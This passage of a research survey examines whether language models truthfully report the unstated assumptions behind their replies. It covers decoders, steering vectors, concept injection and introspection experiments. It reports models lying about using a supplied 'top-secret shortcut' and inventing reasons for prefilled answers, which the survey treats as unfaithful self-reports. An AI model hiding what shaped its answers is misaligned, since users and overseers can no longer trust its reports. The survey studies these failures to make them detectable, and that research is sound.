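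The decoder's training data also lacks examples of a default reading that arose without a clue, because Choi and colleagues kept only the cases in which a clue had made a difference.

### Causes the model did not report

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) made a decoder's answers easier to check by placing an encoder between the activations and the decoder. For each token, the encoder picks the 16 most active concepts from a list of 32,768, without seeing the question. The decoder receives only those concepts, so a tester can look up which ones an answer could have come from. Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder to predict the next words of web text from the activations, then trained the decoder on Choi and colleagues' data.

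In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for prime numbers it couldn't work out unaided, such as the 9,950th, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked the model afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever method of its own. Decoders revealed the hint much more often than the model did. The most successful version bypassed the list of concepts, and an ordinary LatentQA decoder did almost as well.

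This is a clear case of a false report, but weaker evidence that a decoder can identify what a model *used*. The activations came from the message containing the shortcut, and one LatentQA answer only noted that the question contained the answer and repeated the number. In this case, the shortcut's presence was enough to show that the model used it, because the model couldn't have answered without it. But finding a mention of Leeds in the activations doesn't show that the reply depended on Leeds.

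When there is no clue, a decoder may fall back on its own assumptions. Choi and colleagues' decoder starts as a copy of the model under study, so both probably tend to assume the United States. If the decoder answers "the United States" for the rent question with no clues, the tester should also give it activations from an arithmetic problem. Getting the same answer would suggest that the decoder is guessing.

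Checking which concepts are active helps, though their descriptions can be vague. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, while the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of a highly active concept included legal or formal contexts, but it also included full stops. Huang and colleagues accept that it is hard to test directly why a model refused.

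The evidence was better for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and times and dates appeared in about 30% of the decoder's answers about such comparisons. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates, which is evidence that dates influenced the answer as well as being represented in the model.

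### Changing the assumption

The simplest form of steering adds a list of numbers, or vector, to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

To steer the model from the United States towards England, the tester can set v to the average activations before English replies minus the average before American replies. The number α sets the strength of the steering. The prompt stays the same, and the model continues from the altered activations.

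Chen and colleagues used their probes' weights as steering vectors. For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, and steered the model in opposite directions, such as towards high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 then tried to match each reply to the direction of steering, where guessing would be right about half the time. The table compares probes trained on the added message with probes trained on the user's own message.

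| Attribute | Accuracy, added message | Accuracy, user's message | Steering success, added message | Steering success, user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The probes that were slightly better at reading an attribute were worse at changing the replies, so the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the best guide to what the model uses. In one case, the model originally suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After Chen and colleagues steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it wrote that there were no direct flights. A user couldn't tell from such a reply that an assumption about their income had shaped it.

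Choi and colleagues used their decoder to steer the model instead. They changed the model's activations in 20 small steps to move the decoder's answer, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon, and checked whether the model's own output followed. Steering through a decoder that read all the layers usually changed the output. A decoder that read a single middle layer identified attributes about as well but was much worse at changing the output. Its answer could move to the new country while the model's output mostly stayed with the old one.

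In a second test, small groups of 14, 26 and 8 neurons influenced whether the model treated a user as being from France, India or South Korea. Steering these neurons shifted the model's output towards the chosen country, and both kinds of decoder tracked the change fairly well without having been trained on it.

In these tests, the model wrote a short biographical summary with a field for the user's country. Filling in that field is closer to naming an assumption than to acting on it. For the rent question, a tester would also want to see the notice period change.

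### Does the model register that something is missing?

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of ambiguity itself by training probes to distinguish ambiguous questions from clearer rewrites. For example, they paired a question about who was president in 1989 with one that specified Russia. Across three models and two datasets, the probes were right 90.7% to 97.1% of the time. Much of the signal came from one neuron in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B.

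Those neurons also affected the models' behaviour. Zhang and colleagues took ambiguous questions that each model had answered directly and steered the model towards asking for clarification or declining to answer. Altering three neurons in Llama changed its response to 52.0% of the AmbigQA questions, compared with 62.8% when they altered all the neurons. Altering a single neuron had a much smaller effect in Mistral (18.0%) and Gemma (13.2%).

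These probes did far better than the prompted models in Su and Cardie's study, but the comparison isn't fair. Su and Cardie's unambiguous questions were separate questions, while Zhang and colleagues' were rewrites of the ambiguous ones with extra detail, so a probe could partly be detecting that the ambiguous version is shorter or lacks a place name. The signal was already strong before the fifth layer, which would fit this explanation. Probes based on the selected neurons did classify 88.7% to 98.5% of 1,000 trivia questions as clear, but trivia questions tend to be detailed too.

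Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, tested whether steering changes a model's judgment of ambiguity. They averaged the differences in activations between paired ambiguous and clarified sentences. Adding the resulting vector made models more likely to call a sentence ambiguous, and it affected ambiguous sentences more than clear ones, though the effect was weak.

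In one example, the model was asked when the current Dalai Lama was born and reported no ambiguity. After steering, it reported that the question could be slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title, even though "current" specifies which one. Steering can therefore produce false reports of ambiguity as well as true ones. Nikas and colleagues don't claim to have found the model's own representation of ambiguity.

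A Japanese study comes closer to the case of a model acting on a vague instruction. Kaide and Inoue (2026), in *LLMエージェントにおける指示曖昧性の内部表現解析*, an analysis of how agents represent ambiguous instructions, used a task in which models place coloured blocks. A model told to put a green block on top, but not on top of what, may simply choose a position and issue the command. In their illustration, a probe labels the instruction ambiguous while the model carries it out.

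The researchers scored the models' text and the probes on macro F1, which combines precision and recall for both clear and ambiguous instructions. Chance is about 0.5. When the prompt didn't mention ambiguity, Qwen3-14B's text scored between 0.49 and 0.51, and the probe between 0.61 and 0.66. When the prompt told the model to write "AMBIGUOUS" if it couldn't act, the text's best score rose to 0.627. In the condition where the researchers compared the two directly, the text scored 0.624 and the probe 0.625. At least for this model, much of the gap seems to have arisen because the prompt didn't ask about ambiguity.

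The probe scores are low, even at the layer and position that worked best. Kaide and Inoue also warn that their probes show only a correlation and may rely on shortcuts. More importantly, none of these three studies identifies which reading a model followed. Their methods could help check a claim such as "I didn't notice that the country was missing", but not "I assumed England".

### Describing activations without asking a question

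A decoder's question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking nothing. Their method, which Anthropic released in May 2026, trains two copies of a model together. One turns an activation h into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation, the score is

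fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The score does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative during training. They revealed traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implied them.

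The case most like a default reading came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where it replied in Russian, the descriptions showed that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the language of the eventual reply appeared early in the descriptions, and other foreign languages rarely appeared.

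The researchers then found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. This is strong evidence that training had given the model an unstated assumption about the user. A tester would probably not have thought to ask a decoder whether the model represented the user as Russian.

The descriptions also sometimes name people or quote sentences that don't appear in the text. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several tokens. A reader can check these claims against the text, but can't do the same for "the user is American" if it describes only what the model assumed. A tester should look for that claim at many tokens and then try to confirm it by steering.

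Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description, reconstructed activations from the original and edited texts, and used the difference between them as a steering vector. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme, the rhyme changed about half the time. For the rent question, a tester could change "the user is in the United States" to "the user is in England" and see whether the notice period changes.

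Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained decoders that answer questions, and found that rewording a question could shift the decoders' scores by around 10%. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one decoder invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers think such inventions are harder to spot than those in unprompted descriptions, because the question gives the decoder something plausible to build on.

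They make a similar argument about asking the model itself, which can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation when it answers. A description of a single activation is based on less information.

### Words the model is ready to say

Anthropic's J-lens, released in July 2026, looks for something narrower. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, Anthropic explains, it finds the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word at some later point. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate this by measuring how small changes to a layer's activations affect the final layer, at the same token and later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. The lens then gives each token a score:

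lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The function norm rescales the activations, W is the model's own matrix for turning its final activations into token scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words indicate what the model is ready to produce text about, even if it never does.

Gurnee and colleagues also swap concepts. They measure how much of the activation lies along the pattern for each of two words, then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged. In one experiment, they gave Claude a Spanish passage that didn't name its language, with various tasks in separate runs. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude processed each question.

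| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first three kinds of answer almost always changed to match the swap, while the last two hardly changed. "Spanish" was about equally visible through the lens in every task. This confirms the objection to probes, because the lens showed the language even where changing it made little difference to the answer.

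The lens can also miss information that a model uses. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but the lens showed a number for the width only when the researchers asked for it. So a reply may depend on the United States even if a tester finds no trace of it.

In the Spanish experiment, the model would report French but continue in Spanish after the same swap, so a model's report about a text and its continuation of that text can depend on different parts of its activations. Answering the rent question should be like answering the currency question, since the model has to look up a rule for a country it has inferred. But if the model writes "30 days" because that phrase is common in contracts, it may be doing something more like continuing a text. Swapping "California" for "Scotland" could help distinguish the two cases, because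 only a reply that depended on California should change to Scotland's three months.

Swaps worked fairly well for countries, the most reliable category. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model's answers about the capital, language and continent changed to match. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the standard swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and a double-strength swap succeeded in 101. The basic lens covers only single-token words, so a concept such as "private tenancy" would need an extended version.

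Nobody seems to have used either of Anthropic's methods to test a model's report on a vague instruction. Both have revealed things that a model inferred without saying so, such as a user's native language or the language of a passage.

### Steering the reading while the prompt stays the same

The most informative experiment would steer which country the model assumes and record both its reply and its report. Chen and colleagues recorded only replies, and Choi and colleagues compared the model's output with a decoder's answers, not with the model's own report. Gurnee and colleagues did compare reports with other outputs, but the two came from separate runs. For the rent question, the experiment could work as follows.

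1. Find a steering vector for England as opposed to the United States, using questions about subjects other than rent increases.
2. Ask the bare rent question 20 times without steering and 20 times with it.
3. After each reply, stop steering and ask which country, if any, the answer assumed. Keep the altered activations from the question and reply in memory, because recomputing them from the text would erase the change.
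4. Repeat the test with a random vector of the same size. Also steer the model on a question where no country matters, to check that the vector doesn't simply make it write "England" everywhere.

Suppose that without steering, the model never gives English rules and never reports England. The table uses invented numbers to show four possible results with steering.

| Result | English replies | Reports of England |
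|---|---|---|
| Neither moves | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Only the reply moves | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Only the report moves | 1 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Both move | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

If neither the output nor the report changes, the experiment provides little evidence about the report. The vector may be too weak, apply to the wrong layer, or capture something the model doesn't use. Choi and colleagues' single-layer decoder read attributes well but largely failed to change the output. The tester should try other layers and strengths before concluding that the country plays no part.

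If the reply changes but the report does not, the report is unfaithful. In this case, the model gives English rules but reports that it assumed the United States or no country. It may be reporting what assistants usually assume, without using its altered activations or its own reply. This result would be particularly damaging because the reply itself contains evidence that the model assumed England.

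If the steering vector changes what the model says it assumed but not the assumption behind its reply, the model will give American or general rules and then name England. The Spanish experiment produced this pattern when the task was to continue the text. A vector taken from the J-lens may be especially likely to produce it, because the lens selects patterns for their effect on what the model will say. The control question from step 4 helps show whether the vector just makes the model more likely to say "England".

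If the reply and the report both change, the country represented by the vector can influence the reply. We would expect a faithful report to change with the reply, but this result doesn't yet show that the original reply assumed the United States. Steering towards England adds a country, so it has the same weakness as writing "in England" in the prompt.

It is therefore worth also removing the American assumption without putting another in its place. If v is the vector for the United States, scaled to length 1, the tester can subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

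h′ = h − (h · v)v

If the American replies become general, they probably depended on that assumption, and a faithful report should no longer mention the United States. Swaps can provide similar evidence. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present, so a successful swap suggests that the model was already using that concept.

Even then, the model could have inferred England from its own reply, as in the Form 4A example. To check this, the tester can paste the steered replies into new conversations with an unsteered copy of the model and ask the same question. If the copy reports England just as often, the text of the reply was enough to infer it. To find out whether the model can draw on anything more, the tester needs replies that don't reveal the country.

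## Testing whether the report draws on the model's own state

"About three months" is a reply of this kind, since it fits both Scotland and California. In an invented example, 40 users ask the rent question in different words, and the model gives each of them this reply. Swapping countries in the activations shows that the reply depended on Scotland in 30 cases and on California in 10. If the model always reports Scotland, it is right 75% of the time, but it could do this by guessing from its usual behaviour. It would be wrong in all ten cases where it departed from its default.

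The guess is good enough for a developer who only wants to know how the model usually reads rent questions. But the users who received one of the ten unusual replies have the most reason to ask, and the guess doesn't help them.

Researchers test whether a model can do better than guess by comparing its predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it, or by altering its activations and checking whether its report changes.

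### A second model as the observer

Nisbett and Wilson's observers saw only a summary of what the participants had read. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made the test fairer by training their observer on the behaviour it had to predict. Their test has four steps.

1. Give model A many short prompts and record a property of each answer. If A continues the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo", the second character is "o".
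2. Train A on questions about these answers, such as what the second character of its response to that list would be.
3. Train model B on the same number and mix of questions about A's answers.
4. Test both on datasets that neither saw in training. If A predicts its own answers better than B does, A has information about itself that the examples didn't supply.

The questions concern a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical wording and answer the prompt. The models also had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

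Before this training, models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. When Llama 3.1 70B was model A and GPT-4o was model B, Llama predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the new behaviour. The model's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour better than its old one.

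The method worked only on simple tasks. Models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't help them with related tasks that required self-knowledge. The method may therefore not work for replies to the rent question, which are closer in length to a story than to the name of a country.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behavior by working out internally what it would answer and then identifying the relevant property of that answer. A more basic difficulty is that, for the rent question, this would reveal only the default reading, as asking in a new conversation does.

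Other comparisons between models have given mixed results. Song, Hu and Mahowald found no evidence in 2025 that the open models they tested had special access to their own knowledge of language. They compared each model's answers to questions about grammar with the probabilities it gave to the sentences themselves. If a model had special access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model.

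*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, without special training, models on average predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). One of its four tasks resembles reporting a reading. The model sees a reply and five versions of a question, the original and four paraphrases, and has to pick the one that produced the reply. Nine of the ten models in the results scored between 36% and 47%, while guessing would give 20%.

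But Naphade and colleagues also showed how a model can predict its own behaviour without examining its current state. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to certain prompts with particular words. It then became better at answering questions about what its first word would be, although it had not been trained on such questions. It had apparently stored a fact about how it behaves. *Introspection in LLMs*, which proposes a definition of introspection, excludes recalled facts of this kind and requires the model to form its report on the spot.

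Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also require introspection to be more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models reasoned about their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. The models could appear to know something about it and still fail this test. A model that rereads "Form 4A" to find out which country it assumed also fails, because anyone else can reread it with no more computation.

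To apply the observer test to readings, a tester could train both models on A's replies to vague questions about deposits, repairs and eviction. Each model would then predict the country assumed in A's reply to a differently worded question about rent. The tester should separately score the cases where A departs from its default.

### Adding a concept and asking about it

The observer test measures what a model can predict about its tendencies. To find out whether a report depends on the model's state during a particular run, Lindsey created that state by concept injection, which meant he steered the model with a known concept and asked it whether it noticed anything. Lindsey sets four requirements for a report to count as introspective, and each rules out a different kind of report on the rent question.

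| Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The report is accurate | Reporting Scotland when the reply assumed California |
| The report would change if the state changed | Always reporting the United States because assistants usually assume it |
| The state doesn't influence the report through text already written | Inferring England from "Form 4A" |
| The model registers the state before naming it | Writing "Scotland" only because the activations make that word more likely |

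Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet the fourth requirement. Lindsey asks the model whether it detects anything unusual, and a tendency to write the injected word isn't enough to answer that question.

Lindsey obtained a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. In the test prompt, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so in half the trials. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

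Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best layer and strength. None of the released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so their false-positive rate is probably below 3%. But some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals produced many false positives. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* quotes Lindsey as seeing no clear trend across models, so the results don't establish that more capable models will do better.

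Lindsey checked whether the injection simply made the model say yes, and found that it didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions. In another version, the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention an injected concept such as bread without claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

The explanation in the prompt mattered, however. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised an injected concept.

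Lederman and Mahowald later tested two open models on 821 concepts, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (商傳媒, 2026). Qwen3-235B flagged up to 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B up to 31.7%, and neither flagged anything when there was no injection. These rates are higher than Lindsey's 20%, but they aren't comparable because Lindsey's figure also required the model to name the concept.

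Lederman and Mahowald concluded that detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on different mechanisms. The model may name the right concept because the injection makes it likely to mention that concept in answer to any question. This distinction matters for reports of readings because a user who is told only that something is unusual doesn't learn which country the reply assumed.

### Words the model did not choose

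Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the rent question because Lindsey asks the model about an answer already in the conversation. The experiment uses a *prefill*, text that someone else writes and presents as the model's own reply.

Lindsey asked models to read a sentence and give the word that came to mind. Lindsey then replaced the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

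A model could have reached this conclusion in two ways. It could have reread the sentence, worked out what it would have said and seen that "bread" doesn't fit, much as anyone reading the conversation could. Or it could have used its activations from just before the answer, which may contain a prediction of the word it was about to write. If it did use them, changing those activations should change its reply even though the text stays the same.

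Lindsey therefore injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the prefilled answer. Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own word more often and made up a reason for using it. In one case, the reason was so strange that the model retracted it. Lindsey repeated the experiment with 50 sentence-word pairs and added several controls.

| Test | Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
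| Inject the matching concept before the answer | The model disowns the word less often | The model judges only from the text |
| Inject a random concept before the answer | The model disowns the word more often than with the matching concept | Any disturbance makes the model accept the word |
| Inject the matching concept after the answer, during the question | No similar effect | The concept only biases the model's reply to the question |
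| Ask the model to copy the original sentence during the injection | It can still do so | The injection overwrites what the model read |

Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, though many other Claude models showed it to some degree. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly past the middle of the model. Injecting at the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts, about two-thirds of the way through, had no effect here. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models use different mechanisms in different situations. A model that can't detect an injected thought may therefore still recognise its own answer, or the reverse.

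The conversations with and without the injection contained the same sentence, the same word and the same question. Since the model replied differently, its reply must have depended on something other than the text. For our purposes, this experiment is better evidence than the detection of injected thoughts, because the model is reporting on an earlier answer without being told to look for anything in its activations.

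The result also shows how such a report can go wrong. The model never chose "bread", so it was wrong to claim the word as its own. Its report reflected the altered activations, but it confabulated its explanation. A report on the rent question could likewise combine a claim that draws on the model's state, such as "I meant to answer for Scotland", with an invented reason, such as "because you wrote 'flat'".

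The injection may instead have changed what the model took the sentence to be about, so that "bread" seemed a natural response when the model worked out its answer again. Copying the sentence correctly doesn't rule this out, because a model can retain the words while associating them with bread. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between recomputing the answer from the text and consulting an earlier intention.

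### Prefilling an answer that follows another reading

The same design can test whether a model recognises a reading as its own. Suppose a model usually answers the rent question with the American figure of 30 days. The tester prefills "At least two months", the English rule, and then asks, "Is that the answer you meant to give, or was it an accident?" The table shows invented results for 20 runs of each condition.

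| Prefilled answer | Injected concept | Model disowns the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None | 1 of 20 |
| At least two months | None | 14 of 20 |
| At least two months | England, before the answer | 5 of 20 |
| At least two months | Japan, before the answer | 13 of 20 |
| At least two months | England, after the answer | 14 of 20 |

The difference between the first two rows could come from the text alone, since a model could use information about its own default to identify two months as an unusual answer for it. The third row tests whether the model uses its earlier activations. It does if injecting England beforehand makes the model accept the English answer, but injecting Japan or injecting later does not.

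The experiment may be harder with readings than with single words. "Bread" is a bizarre response to most sentences, but two months is a sensible answer to the rent question, so a model might accept it even without an injection. The injection could then make little difference. The tester should therefore pick a reading that the model almost never follows. The prefill should also be short, because a paragraph on English law would produce activations representing England even without an injection, and the report could draw on those.

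A model may accept an answer without being able to name the reading behind it. To test whether it can name the reading, the tester can prefill "About three months" in every run, injecting the concept of Scotland before the reply in half the runs and California in the other half. The tester then stops the injection and asks which country the answer assumed. Invented results might look like this.

| Injected country | Reports Scotland | Reports California | Total |
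|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| California | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The report matches the injected country in 29 of 40 runs. Someone who sees only the text would be right half the time on average, whatever rule they used, because the text is the same in all 40. Guessing would produce at least 29 matches only about 0.3% of the time.

The injection is needed to put the model in different states while the words stay the same. Without it, all 40 runs would leave the model in practically the same state, as in Shkolnikov's "DONE" experiment, and the model could not tell them apart in its reports.

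A match would show that the report can draw on a country represented in the model's state, but not that this representation produced the reply, since the tester wrote it. Testing that requires replies the model wrote itself.

### A signal that depends on the prompt

A user normally asks for a report after the model has finished its reply, so the information the report needs must still be available then. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether such information remains available in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They applied a steering vector only while the model processed a first exchange with fixed wording. They then removed the vector, kept the stored activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Those activations were its only source of information about the injection.

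The experiment measured the probability that the next word would be "yes", averaged over nine concepts. One condition added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, together with the summary of Lindsey's paper.

| Prompt | Probability of "yes" without injection | Probability of "yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Question with the document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

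The document raised the probability of a correct "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9% and the probability of a false "yes" by only 0.6 percentage points. Average accuracy across the conditions with and without an injection rose from about 50%, which is chance, to roughly 70% ((39.9% + 99.2%) / 2).

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three. The model therefore carried information about the injection that mostly didn't appear in its answer.

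They don't know why. Training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, and they cite a result from Macar and colleagues that fits this idea. In Gemma 3 27B, suppressing activity related to refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%.

In a further test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a numbered list whose order changed between trials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues scored it by mutual information, which measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the concept:

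I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here X is the injected concept, Y is the model's answer and H is uncertainty in bits. Nine equally likely concepts give an uncertainty of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits of information, slightly more than narrowing nine possibilities down to three. This result came from activations at layer 62, near the end of the model. There, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Results will probably differ in a similar way between countries.

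The effect of the prompt is hard to interpret. The best accuracy, 84%, came from a prompt with meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient. Describing the intervention incorrectly, as a change to the model's weights, worked about as well as describing it correctly. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document on introspection had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. So models don't simply learn how to examine themselves from the document.

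Injection also affected some unrelated answers. It barely changed answers to plain factual questions, but it changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, that probability changed more on those questions than on the questions about introspection. *Introspection or entropy?* examines the same problem in open models and presents evidence that these models don't meet the paper's criteria for introspection.

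If a model denies having assumed a country, a tester should therefore try other wordings before concluding that it has no information about the reading. Each wording also needs trials with nothing to report. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a poetic document about attention instead, the model gave "yes" a probability of 47% with no injection. A tester who ran only injected trials could have mistaken that high probability for better detection.

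### Whether detection amounts to introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such results don't establish introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. The report must show privileged access, meaning that the input alone isn't enough to produce it. It must also involve *second-order computation*, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

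Even very accurate reports may not meet the second condition. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own state. Using activations doesn't make a report introspective either, since a model uses them for every task, including deciding whether a film review is positive.

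Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about people's actions into two groups according to the activations each sentence produced in a Llama model. They showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, but the labels also correlated with the sentences' meaning, such as whether they described something unethical. When Singh and colleagues derived the labels in a way that broke this connection, accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always giving the more common label.

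The second experiment used conflicts between what a model knows and what the prompt claims, for example a prompt claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict which of three labels described the strength of each competing belief. Singh and colleagues also trained simple classifiers that received only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them in context. For Llama 3 70B, the classifiers were right 50% of the time for the correct belief and 55% for the false one, while the model was right 46% and 54% of the time.

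This is the same kind of inference the housing adviser makes. A tester with 40 differently worded rent questions could train a classifier on the wording alone and measure how often it picks the right country. The model's reports would have to be right more often than the classifier. The test with "About three months" avoids this problem because every run has the same wording.

Singh and colleagues also re-analyzed concept injection, which does meet the first condition. Lindsey's models only had to tell an injection from no injection, so they could have succeeded by noticing that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept.

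Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result, with few false positives on ordinary trials, but they labelled many of the "obsessed" trials as injections. When they could also report that the text had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer that someone had altered its activations, while Qwen strongly favoured the answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed the harder test. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they think training could probably teach models to tell manipulated activations from manipulated text.

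For the rent question, it matters little whether a model can distinguish an injection from a prompt, because the user wants to know whether Scotland shaped the reply, not how the model came to represent it. Singh and colleagues note that a genuine monitor could represent what its states are about without representing where they came from. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that they haven't shown second-order computation, and claim only that the model can report which concept someone injected. A model needs only that kind of access to report its reading faithfully.

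The possibility that models detect only irregularities is a more serious problem, because a default reading isn't irregular. A model that assumes American law, as it usually does, has nothing unusual in its activations to detect. It could detect every injection and still be unable to report its default, so injection detection rates are weak evidence of how well models would report ordinary assumptions.

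### Results that would settle the disagreement

The evidence that models have some access to their internal states comes from experiments whose results the text can't explain. In Lindsey's experiments, changing only a model's earlier activations changed its answers about a prefilled word. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept, removed it, and could often still recover which concept it had been. A general sense that something was irregular wouldn't explain that result.

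Sceptics can reply that these effects are unreliable, vary with the prompt and often have simpler explanations. Shiller's review *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026) provides the broadest support for this view. It repeats earlier injection experiments on a wide range of models, tests explanations that don't involve introspection, and examines how accurate answers relate to models' tendency to deny having mental states. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors account for much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it, but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

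Two experiments on the rent question would separate these views.

| Experiment | If reports draw on the model's state | If reports come from the text or the default |
|---|---|---|
| Inject Scotland or California behind the same question and reply | Reports follow the injected country | Reports are the same for both countries |
| Ask about replies the model wrote itself, using differently worded questions and no injection | The model does better than a trained observer on the unusual cases | The observer does as well as the model |

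The second experiment is more demanding and matters more to users. A tester would label each reply by swapping countries in the activations, then compare the model's reports with those of another model, B, trained on the first model's behaviour. If the model passed the first experiment but failed the second, it could detect a strong artificial signal but not the weaker traces of an ordinary assumption. If it passed both, its reports would contain information that the user couldn't get by rereading the conversation or learning the model's habits.

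Neither experiment would meet Singh and colleagues' second condition, which requires evidence from inside the model that reporting involves a process separate from the task. A researcher could look for a part of the model that affects only the reports. If disabling it made the reports no more accurate than guesses while the replies still followed Scotland or California, the model would have a separate mechanism for reporting. Macar and colleagues have taken a first step by tracing how Gemma 3 27B detects injections.

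Outside researchers can run these experiments only on open models. Shiller argues that simpler explanations account for similar results in those models, so researchers with access to the most capable models now have to show that theirs are different.

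## Training models to report their assumptions

Developers train models to be accurate about the world but seldom about themselves. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) suggests that this is one reason models often explain their own behaviour wrongly. If so, training them to report correctly should help, but developers first have to find out which reports are correct.

### Rewarding explanations that match the model's behaviour

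Cheah and colleagues get this information from the model's own answers. Their reward uses the two quantities behind the Phi-CCT: influence (whether inserted text changes the answer) and mention (whether the explanation contains that text). The training has six steps.

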